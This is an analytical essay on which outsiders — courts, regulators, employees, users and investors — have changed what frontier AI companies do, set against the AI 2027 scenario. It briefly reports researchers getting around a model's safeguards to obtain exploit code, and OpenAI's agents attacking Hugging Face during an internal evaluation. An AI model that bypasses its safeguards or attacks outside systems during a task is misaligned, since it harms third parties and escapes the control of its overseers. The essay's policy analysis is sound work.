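Imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely, even without new evidence. Before the 1976 American presidential election, John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. He reported in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978) that each group tended to think the result it had imagined was more likely. Carroll attributed this to availability, Tversky and Kahneman's term for judging an event's likelihood by how easily it comes to mind.

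In *Self-Relevant Scenarios as Mediators of Likelihood Estimates and Compliance* (1982), W. Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter gave some American householders information about cable television and asked others to imagine enjoying it at home. About 47 percent of those who had imagined it later subscribed, compared with about 20 percent of the others. Subscribing to cable is a much smaller matter than forming a view about superintelligence, but the experiment suggests that imagining something can affect people's later behaviour as well as the answers they give immediately afterwards.

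Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely. Steven Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985) asked students to imagine catching a fictitious disease. Students who read about concrete symptoms, such as headaches and muscle pain, thought they were more likely to catch it. Those who imagined vague symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to catch it than students who hadn't imagined the disease.

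This result may matter more for background actors than for protagonists. A chief executive at the head of a table is easy to picture, but a lawsuit that drags through three courts or a gradual loss of customers is hard to picture, like the inflamed liver. Readers who struggle to imagine such events may conclude that they are unlikely. Edward Hirt and Keith Markman (1995) tested a partial remedy in *Multiple Explanation*. People who had explained why one outcome might happen became less biased towards it after explaining a plausible alternative. The prizes that the *AI 2027* team offered for alternative scenarios could have a similar effect, at least on the people who write them.

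### Credit for leaders

In *The Romance of Leadership* (1985), James Meindl, Sanford Ehrlich and Janet Dukerich argued that people use leadership to explain company results whose real causes are complicated. They examined *Wall Street Journal* coverage of 34 large American companies and found more emphasis on leadership when performance was good. They also gave people short descriptions of companies, and these readers attributed more to the leader when results were extreme than when ordinary.

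*AI 2027* ends with either extinction or the settlement of the solar system, so this tendency might lead readers to look for an equally important decision-maker. But the study doesn't prove that crediting leaders is a mistake, since leaders may have more influence in extraordinary years.

Roberto Weber, Colin Camerer and colleagues (2001) removed this ambiguity in *The Illusion of Leadership* by using a game in which they knew the real cause of success. Everyone's earnings depended partly on the lowest effort that anyone in the group chose. Pairs usually cooperate in this game, while groups of about ten usually fail, because a single cautious player lowers everyone's earnings. In each group, a randomly chosen leader urged the others to choose a high effort. The large groups still did badly, and their members rated their leaders lower than members of the small groups did, blaming the leaders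 for a result that came mostly from group size.

Frontier AI companies may be in a similar position. If competition would push almost any chief executive to make the same choice, a reader could credit that executive with an outcome that competition made nearly inevitable. Whether competition has this effect depends on how much executives differ.

### How much executives change companies

In *Managing with Style* (2003), Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar measured how much individual managers affect company policies. They tracked top managers who moved between large American companies from 1969 to 1999 and checked whether each manager's old and new employers adopted similar policies. Adding the managers' identities to a statistical model that already allowed for lasting differences between companies explained, on average, a little over four percentage points more of the variation in policies.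 Managers seemed to matter especially for acquisitions, dividends and cost-cutting.

That is a modest share of the variation, but still a real effect if the managers caused it. C. Edward Fee, Charles Hadlock and Joshua Pierce doubted that they did in *Managers with and without Style* (2013). A board that wants to expand may hire someone known for expansion, so the change in policy might come from the board. They therefore studied chief executives who left because of death, illness or ordinary retirement. They did not find unusually large changes in company policy afterwards, which suggests that much of Bertrand and Schoar's effect comes from boards choosing managers who suit their plans.

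Morten Bennedsen, Francisco Pérez-González and Daniel Wolfenzon (2020) found stronger evidence that executives matter. In *Do CEOs Matter?*, they studied Danish companies whose chief executives were hospitalized and found that profitability and investment fell. Absences among other senior executives had no similar effect. The declines were larger in growing companies and in industries that rely on highly skilled staff, and both descriptions fit frontier AI companies. But a company can perform worse without its chief executive and still make the same choices, so we can't infer from these results whether a different person would have withheld Agent-2.

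None of these studies settles how much individual executives affect what AI companies do. Bertrand and Schoar's method needs people who have led more than one company, so it can't separate the effect of a founder who has stayed from that of the company itself. An average over decades of ordinary business decisions is also weak evidence about a single vote on whether to shut down a dangerous model. Still, the evidence makes it unsafe to assume that executives are interchangeable, or that knowing who is in charge explains most of what a company does.

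### Experiments on readers of AI stories

*Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports three experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. People who read headlines about AI threatening humanity became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This is evidence against the idea that frightening forecasts distract readers from other problems. However, headlines are much shorter than scenarios, and the experiments varied the danger described but not who could prevent it.

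No published experiment appears to have tested whether the choice of protagonist makes an AI scenario more convincing. The experiments on conjunctions, imagination and leadership make such an effect plausible, but none varied how many people made the decisions in a story. A direct test would be fairly inexpensive. Researchers could write two versions of a scenario with the same technology, dates and ending. In one, a chief executive would keep the best model secret and later shut it down, while in the other a regulator would order both steps. Readers randomly assigned to one version would estimate how likely the ending was and how much a chief executive, a court or a company's customers could do to change it.

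## The record of events: regulators and courts

In *AI 2027*, Congress and the courts are too slow and poorly informed to affect OpenBrain, and only the executive branch could stop it. Between October 2025 and December 2026, state attorneys general, judges, legislators and the White House tried to influence real frontier companies. Under the removal test, any of them counts if it changed what a company trained, released, withheld or disclosed.

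Prominent cases can show that officials and plaintiffs sometimes change what AI companies do, but not how often. Suppose they challenge AI companies 200 times in a year and change something important four times. If journalists cover only those four cases, their readers will greatly overestimate the power of outsiders. Readers can also underestimate it, because a company that drops a plan when its lawyers warn of a lawsuit leaves no case to study. *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Priest and Klein, 1984) argues that people tend to settle disputes whose result they can predict, so the ones that reach a verdict are unusually close and a poor guide to the others.

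### The attorneys general and OpenAI

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and state attorneys general supervise charities. It could not turn its business arm into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) if the attorney general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, or of California, where it is based, objected. In December 2024 it proposed a structure in which the nonprofit would no longer control the business. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, it announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The final agreements followed in late October.

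The terms of OpenAI's restructuring include 20 concessions, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigned against it. The group thinks the most important is that directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they make decisions about safety and security. The nonprofit also keeps a Safety and Security Committee that can halt a model's release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board and may attend the company's board meetings only as an observer.

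OpenAI's corporate structure would probably look quite different without the attorneys general, but it is harder to tell whether they have changed what happens to its models. Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its questions had held up other models. He said nobody at the company had pushed back. A delayed release would count as a change under the removal test, but the public doesn't know when these delays happened. Kolter had told O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. The attorneys general deserve no credit for a requested delay that came before October 2025, but they deserve some for a later one, because they turned an internal policy that OpenAI could have dropped into a promise to two states.

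OpenAI's compliance has been mixed. The agreements gave it a year to appoint a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board. Ten months in, Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had appointed two new directors but put each of them on both boards. Both run companies that are large enough customers of OpenAI to be profiled on its website. The group also found no public evidence that the safety committee, whose members are all part-time, has any staff of its own. OpenAI hasn't explained which decisions it counts as "safety and security", so outsiders can't tell which ones need the committee's approval, or whether it had any part in the decisions that preceded the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI could answer some of these questions in its first annual report on its mission, which is another of the 20 concessions.

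Outsiders therefore helped decide which insiders sit on the committee that can stop a release, but its members still decide whether to use that power. A scenario can easily miss this kind of influence. In *AI 2027*, a different rule about who sits on the Oversight Committee could have changed its 6–4 vote.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of it. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see how the Pentagon was using Claude. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her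 *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

On February 24, 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to drop both limits. Otherwise, he would either invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions or declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might spy on or sabotage the military. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

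On March 9, Anthropic filed two cases, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. The courts have so far disagreed.

| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (DC Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Main targets of the challenge | Trump's order to all agencies, Hegseth's ban on contractors, and a risk label under a military procurement law | A second risk label, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
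| First ruling | Late March: the judge blocked the measures while the case continued | April 8: the judges refused to suspend the label |
| Main ruling | August 27: the measures were unlawful | September 25: the label was lawful, by two votes to one |
| Latest step | The judge said she would set out the remedy in a separate order | October 13: Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair process. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo, which it wrote after two of the three measures had been announced. The government originally argued that Anthropic might interfere with Claude during a military operation, but later conceded that the company had no access to the model once the Pentagon was running it. The day after the Pentagon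 finalised the label, the official who had written the memo told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract. Lin also said that the Pentagon remained free to buy AI from another supplier.

The appeals judges gave the executive much more latitude. In April they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that balancing the risks of a new technology was Hegseth's job. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the majority found "ample support" for the supply chain risk label.

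Much of the disagreement is about what follows from nobody fully understanding how large AI models work. The government conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so she thought this lack of understanding couldn't justify singling out Anthropic. At the May hearing in Washington, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao suggested that AI's unpredictability, together with the government's distrust of the supplier, might be enough to justify the supply-risk label, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On that view, the Pentagon could apply the label to almost any AI company it stopped trusting.

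The case isn't over. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on November 20 that the full court would probably rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three reversals are fairly weak evidence unless we also know how many such rulings the full court left in place. Congress may settle the question first. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reported that by late July a defence bill included a ban on labelling American companies as supply chain risks for declining contract terms.

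The Pentagon fails the removal test here, at least up to Lin's August ruling, because Anthropic kept both limits. Lin's court is harder to classify. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government didn't rebut, that without her March order it would lose billions of dollars of revenue in 2026. A company facing such a loss might have given in, or had less to spend on its next model. The order made it easier for Anthropic's chief executive to refuse the president, so the court may have changed the outcome by helping an insider's decision stand.

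The speed of the court's order also matters for *AI 2027*, where the leaders of five AI companies decide not to sue when the president closes their AGI projects. Anthropic sued within ten days of Trump's order and won temporary protection less than three weeks later. A real president who tried to take over OpenBrain's rivals could expect a similarly quick lawsuit and court order. He might still win, since the scenario's takeover happens during a race with China, and judges who share Katsas's view of national security might allow it.

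### "The fight over Fable"

In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander credited *AI 2027* with predicting "something like the fight over Fable". He had written in April 2025 that AI-enabled hacking would frighten people before AI-enabled biological weapons did, and that governments would then face intense pressure to intervene. He expected governments to treat AI companies rather like uranium miners, without fully nationalising them.

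Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. On the same day it gave a small group of trusted partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Their report reached the US government, which placed both models under export control on June 12.

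The order barred foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic, from accessing the models. Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order* explains the legal basis. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving a foreign national in the United States access to controlled technology counts as exporting it to that person's country. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it complied by withdrawing the models from everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and that a narrow flaw didn't justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

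Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped defuse the dispute, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. Anthropic promised to give the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with help from its technical staff and significant computing power. It presents these promises partly as an extension of existing work. But The Next Web's *US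 lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, which suggests that the promises were among the conditions for dropping it.

Opinions differ on who won. *Fable 6 The Return of the King* calls the result a "big win" for Anthropic but objects that officials were still making such decisions case by case. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes a fragile truce and points out that open hostility with the administration could have endangered Anthropic's plans to go public. Anthropic seems to have won the argument about Fable itself, which came back with the same underlying abilities. In Anthropic's own tests, every model, including some much weaker ones, could reproduce the exploit in Amazon's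 report. The government won something more lasting. It showed that it could take a frontier model off the market in an evening, and it secured access to future models before their release.

The order clearly passes the removal test. Without it, Fable would have stayed on sale in June, and the new classifier would have come later or not at all. The episode supports *AI 2027*'s claim that the executive branch is the actor that can stop a company. In both the episode and the scenario, a few cabinet members and a chief executive settled matters in private.

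The government acted against a model that was already on sale. Amazon's researchers could find the flaw because they could use Fable, whereas nobody outside OpenBrain can test Agent-4. The order might still be a precedent for unreleased models, since it applied to Anthropic's foreign employees as well as its customers. If officials knew that a company was using a model internally, export controls could immediately take it away from a large part of the research staff, although American employees could presumably keep using it.

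### Laws that cover models in internal use

Two sets of rules are meant to give officials that kind of knowledge. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Most of its duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in one incident. The framework must cover the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. Companies must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months.

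If OpenBrain were a real Californian company, state officials would have received at least a summary of what it thought Agent-2 might do, which is more than the British government receives in the scenario. But OpenBrain would write the summary itself, and SB 53 doesn't give anyone the power to stop the model. The law also treats a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, though it has a separate category for models that deceive their developers to get around controls. And as algorithms improve, companies may be able to build dangerous models with less computing power than the law's threshold.

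The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused. Under the code's safety chapter, developers of the most capable models should assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development, and report serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of a model's weights, within five days. However, the underlying law mainly covers models offered in Europe, so a company that kept its best model in-house in California could probably avoid much of it.

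These rules have already affected what at least one company discloses. OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to comply with both. Not For Private Gain describes it as a weaker version of the company's older, voluntary Preparedness Framework. The older framework covers models in internal use and commits OpenAI to stop developing a model that reaches critical capabilities, at least until suitable safeguards exist. The new one mostly covers externally deployed models and omits that commitment. The older framework remains in effect, but only the new one exposes OpenAI to penalties under California's law.

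That difference is predictable, because SB 53 fines companies for breaking their own promises, which gives them a reason to promise less. The fines are small, at no more than $1 million per violation, or about a millionth of the $965 billion at which investors valued Anthropic in May. The law passes the removal test for disclosure, since the new framework exists because of it and the EU's code, but there is no comparable evidence yet that it has changed how a company uses a model internally. Some critics have accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. A penalty would show that the state is willing to enforce its rules.

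### The EU's postponement

The best evidence that regulators are slow is the EU's delay of another part of its AI Act. The Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used to choose job applicants or decide who gets a loan, were due to start on August 2, 2026. Six days before that date, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus took effect and postponed them to December 2, 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026. The European Commission had argued that the technical standards that companies needed were not ready.

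The Commission proposed the act in April 2021, so the first of these duties will take effect more than six and a half years later if the new date holds. At the pace METR estimates for Anthropic today, the 16-month postponement spans as much AI progress as 32 months used to. By the time the duties apply, the systems they cover may have little in common with those legislators had in mind.

This supports the view that detailed rules can't keep up, but it is weaker evidence about frontier companies. The duties mainly concern businesses that sell or use AI for sensitive purposes and wouldn't have affected a model that a company used only for its own research. The act's separate duties for general-purpose models, which are closer to the subject of *AI 2027*, began on schedule in August 2025.

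These differences fit the argument that faster AI weakens general rules more than specific orders. The government removed Fable within hours and a judge protected Anthropic within weeks, but neither first had to define what makes an AI system safe. The attorneys general needed ten months of negotiation, even with the unusual advantage that OpenAI couldn't safely complete its restructuring without them. An agency writing a general standard has no similar deadline to impose on a company.

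### Rulings that change conduct and rulings that cost money

A company can lose in court and carry on much as before. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a group of authors sued Anthropic for training its models on their books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. That September Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each of about 500,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files, but it didn't have to withdraw or retrain any models.

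The size of a penalty is a poor guide to how much an outside body affects a company. Anthropic's settlement was very large for a copyright case but came to less than 1 percent of the company's valuation at the time. Under the removal test, it changed little about the company's next model, and Alsup's ruling on fair use may have made training easier by removing a legal risk. The attorneys general, by contrast, changed OpenAI's structure without fining it.

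Having to pay can still change companies' conduct indirectly. Other companies now know that pirated books can cost $3,000 each, so they have good reason to buy their copies. A very large judgment could also leave a company with less to spend on chips. But a company that expects to earn billions from an earlier release may treat possible damages as a business expense. An order to stop or change something constrains such a company more, because it is legally required to comply however much it earns.

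### The lawsuits of autumn 2026

Three lawsuits, all still pending in early December 2026, could produce orders of that kind. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, following a similar suit by Florida in June. According to Tech Policy Press, they allege that the company falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped or failed to discourage people who were considering suicide or violence. If the states win, OpenAI may have to change its product and its advertising. Those changes could matter a great deal to users without affecting the models the company uses for its own research.

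California's suit of November 16 is closer to the events of *AI 2027*. The *Los Angeles Times* reports that the state blames the Hugging Face attack on inadequate safeguards and considers it foreseeable. OpenAI's agents carried out the attack during an internal evaluation. If a court accepted California's argument, it could tell a frontier company how to contain and monitor unreleased models, which would go much further than anything in SB 53. California could sue because the attack had an outside victim, Hugging Face, which had made it public. A dangerous experiment confined to OpenAI's own computers might never have led to a lawsuit.

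In the most ambitious case, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division on November 12. They want a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite as evidence the company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Such warnings can also make insiders look indispensable.

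The suit looks unlikely to succeed. California's unfair competition law allows judges to order a business to stop an unlawful practice, but private plaintiffs generally have to show that they have lost money or property because of it. That is difficult when the main harm hasn't happened yet. A judge would also have to be willing to halt a whole industry under a law that legislators wrote mostly to stop dishonest traders. If the nonprofits won, one judge would have more influence over AI development than any regulator has had so far.

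Timing is a problem for all three. Lin reached her main ruling in under six months, but the facts were mostly undisputed. Cases that depend on what a company knew about its models, or whether a chatbot contributed to a death, often take years. If California's case takes two years, it will end in November 2028, about a year after Lifland and colleagues expect an AI that can replace a frontier company's human researchers. To affect that transition, the state would probably need a temporary order like the one that protected Anthropic in March.

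## The record of events: users, employees and investors

Every frontier company depends on the work and money of its employees, customers and investors, although these groups can't give it orders as a judge can. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff and its largest investor used that dependence to overturn a board decision within five days.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On November 16, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors voted to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive. They announced the next day that he had not been candid with them and that they had lost confidence in him, but gave few details. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion according to Fortune (2024), heard shortly after Altman did. OpenAI's other investors got no warning, and its managers learned of the dismissal from the public announcement, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

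*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* describes a meeting at which senior executives told the directors to explain themselves or resign within 30 minutes, or the executives would quit. On Sunday the directors instead appointed an outsider, Emmett Shear, as interim chief executive. More than 90 percent of the staff then signed a letter threatening to leave, including the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman. Microsoft's chief executive publicly backed Altman and offered jobs to OpenAI employees who left. The board gave in and reinstated Altman. Windows Central's *Strange Sam Altman saga concludes with Altman back as OpenAI CEO* (2023) reports that only one of the old directors joined the new board and that Microsoft received a non-voting seat.

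A law firm later reviewed more than 30,000 documents about the dismissal. According to OpenAI's summary, it found a breakdown in trust between Altman and the board, and concluded that the directors had acted within their authority. They had the legal power to remove the chief executive but couldn't make the removal last. A researcher who resigns alone gives up a salary and leaves the company short one researcher, but a company that loses nearly everyone at once can't train a model. Microsoft's offer made the threat of mass resignation believable, because the staff could move as a group and continue the same work.

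Nearly all the people who settled the matter were directors, executives or staff. Microsoft is a borderline case because it ran the data centres OpenAI used and had a licence to its models, so it knew far more than an ordinary shareholder. Regulators, courts and customers played no part. The crisis is therefore good evidence that insiders determine outcomes, if "insiders" includes the whole staff. It is evidence against the narrower picture in *AI 2027*, where ten people vote and the company obeys. If OpenBrain's committee had voted to shut Agent-4 down at once, engineers who disagreed could have threatened to take their knowledge to a rival.

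The outcome of a dispute about safety is harder to predict. According to an internal memo quoted in *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, the dismissal had nothing to do with the company's safety or security practices. A specific public warning from the directors, like the memo that leaks from OpenBrain, might have split the staff instead of uniting them against the board.

The effect on OpenAI's models is also uncertain. Shear had said two months earlier that he wanted AI development to slow sharply, so OpenAI might have trained its next models more slowly under him. But Altman and much of the staff would probably have continued their work at Microsoft, so the staff's revolt probably had more effect on which company built the next models than on whether they were built at all.

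Employees have this power only while a company needs them. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's staff lose it within a few months. A revolt by real researchers would also work only if it came before AI could replace them.

### Users and GPT-4o

OpenAI's customers won a smaller reversal in August 2025. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many people preferred GPT-4o's warmer manner, and some relied on the model emotionally. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, in which a user said the model had helped them through anxiety and depression.

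Altman promised that Sunday to bring GPT-4o back. Two days later it was a standard option for paying customers again, and he pledged "plenty of notice" before any future removal, according to VentureBeat. OpenAI also gave paying users more access to GPT-5's slower reasoning mode and agreed to show which model was answering.

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. TechRadar reported renewed anger, but this time the company went ahead. It kept selling the model to software developers, and some users began building their own versions (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*).

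OpenAI's main reason was that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). That figure probably understates demand, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying customers. If one user in 20 paid, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those who had a choice. Even so, the group had become small. When users complained in August 2025, OpenAI was trying to win customers over to a new flagship product, and it could satisfy them simply by switching an existing model back on.

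The restoration passes the removal test, because OpenAI would otherwise have left GPT-4o out of ChatGPT. The complaints probably also influenced the personality of later models. OpenAI (2026) explained that some customers had preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth, and that the company thought GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had dealt with most of their concerns. There is no similar evidence that users influenced how capable those models were, or what OpenAI did with its models internally. Users could object to losing GPT-4o because they had used it for months, but nobody outside OpenBrain could have objected to losing Agent-4 for that reason, since only OpenBrain had used it.

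Customers don't necessarily push a company towards safety, either. GPT-4o was known for pleasing people too readily, and its admirers wanted more of that. The eight states suing OpenAI object to a chatbot that encourages delusions. A company that tries to satisfy its most devoted users could therefore make its legal problems worse.

### Customers and the Pentagon dispute

Customers reacted even faster when the Pentagon cut ties with Anthropic on February 27, 2026, after the company refused to drop two limits on military use of Claude. OpenAI announced a deal to replace it the same day. The contract was worth up to $200 million, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*.

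*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) cites data from the research firm Sensor Tower showing that Americans deleted the ChatGPT app 295 percent more often on Saturday than the day before. One-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's app store rose by 775 percent, and by Monday Claude was the most downloaded app across all types of phone in the United States, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

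These figures show a sudden change, but not how many customers OpenAI lost. If one user in 1,000 normally deletes the app each day, an increase of 295 percent would raise that to about four in 1,000. Download rankings count only new downloads, so Claude could lead them while ChatGPT remained far more widely used. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reported that the long-term effect on Anthropic's business was unclear.

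A boycott could still cost OpenAI more than the contract was worth. A ChatGPT Plus subscription costs $20 a month, or $240 a year, so about 830,000 cancellations lasting a year would cost the company $200 million. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that number of cancellations is not implausibly large.

Customers reacted to Anthropic's refusal and OpenAI's agreement, so they can't have caused either. They may have made it easier for Anthropic to keep refusing, though the company told a court that the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars, far more than the revenue from a weekend of downloads. The dispute was about who could use existing models and on what terms. Even a lasting boycott would have affected the training of new models mainly by reducing funding for it.

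### How investors could constrain a company

A frontier company has to pay for computing long before it earns anything from the models it trains. When revenue doesn't cover the bill, the company has to use its savings, sell shares or borrow. Anthropic's filing to go public listed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, according to *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026). *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts the company's total commitments at roughly $900 billion over many years, with $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026.

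Investors have the most influence just before they invest. If too few of them agree to, the company has to spend less, but its executives still choose what to cut. They could postpone a training run, or keep the remaining chips for research and give customers slower service. An investor who refused to invest because of worries about an intelligence explosion might therefore find that the company had protected the research behind those worries.

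A lower share price alone has much less effect. Selling $20 billion of new shares gives the buyers about 1.4 percent of a company valued at $1.4 trillion, or 1.6 percent of one valued at $1.25 trillion. At the lower valuation, existing shareholders are left with a slightly smaller stake, but the company can still buy the same number of chips. A company is in trouble when it can't find buyers near the price it needs.

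Some investors are also suppliers. AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares in stages as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips. Google offered financing with conditions. Zinner points out that such contracts give suppliers rights that their shares don't, but that there is no evidence that any supplier has used these rights to put pressure on Anthropic.

Investors may also want fewer restrictions, and OpenAI's dependence on them could weaken one of the few outside constraints on the company. Its October 2025 agreement with the attorneys general protects the committee that can halt a model's release. A critic of OpenAI's structure told Fortune (2026) that the company might ask the attorneys general to change the agreement if the structure made it hard to go public at a good valuation.

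### The market fall of autumn 2026

Investors became much more cautious that autumn. Euronews' *What happened to OpenAI’s $20bn?* (2026) reported on October 9 that doubts about OpenAI's revenue had unsettled AI shares. By November 5, the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite was about 12 percent below its October record. Krudy's *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (2026) reported that investors were asking whether share prices had risen too far too fast.

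Shares fell again on December 4, partly because of news about OpenAI. The company's annualized revenue was about $50 billion, unchanged from two months earlier and about 20 percent below its internal target, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). The Nasdaq fell 2.4 percent that day, erasing nearly all of the previous week's gains, according to the *Global Times* article *钱”途未卜？* (卓 and 陈, 2026).

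OpenAI had already struggled to raise money. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*, summarises a *Financial Times* report in which one adviser says that no wealthy client wanted to take part. Anthropic completed a record share sale in November. Krudy reported that it had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, but sold 980 million at $83. The figures below also draw on Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

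| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Fundraising in autumn 2026 | Sought $30 billion, then $20 billion; had about $11 billion by early December | About $107 billion, before an option to sell extra shares |
| Valuation | $1.25 trillion, after seeking at least $1.4 trillion | $1.5 trillion, after early expectations of $2 trillion |
| Cash | $130 billion | $131 billion, plus about $117 billion from the sale |
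| Upcoming costs | Expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 | $70.7 billion of commitments due within 12 months of September 30 |
| Stock market listing | Planned for 2027 | November 19, 2026 |

OpenAI lowered both its fundraising target and its valuation. Its decision not to go public in 2026 is harder to attribute to the autumn fall, because OpenAI made it earlier. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Weighs Delay of IPO as Tech Stock Volatility Rattles Advisers* (2026) reported in June that the company was considering a delay because technology shares were volatile. In September, Altman publicly gave AI safety as the reason. Hetzscholdt's *Why OpenAI Paused Its IPO* (2026) argues that high costs and unstable valuations also contributed. Market conditions probably influenced the date of the listing, but nobody outside the company can say how much.

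None of this amounts to a cut in training. OpenAI raised its forecast of how much cash it would use in 2026. It may not have been spending more than planned, since a company also uses up more cash when its revenue disappoints, but it hadn't cut costs enough to make up for the missing revenue. Many large banks still expect technology companies' investment to grow through 2027, according to 卓 and 陈. The roughly $9 billion missing from OpenAI's $20 billion would cover less than three months at its current rate.

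### Who votes at Anthropic

Anthropic's new shareholders supplied more than $100 billion and got almost no say in how the company spends it. Anthropic warned in its October 2026 filing that holders of publicly traded shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

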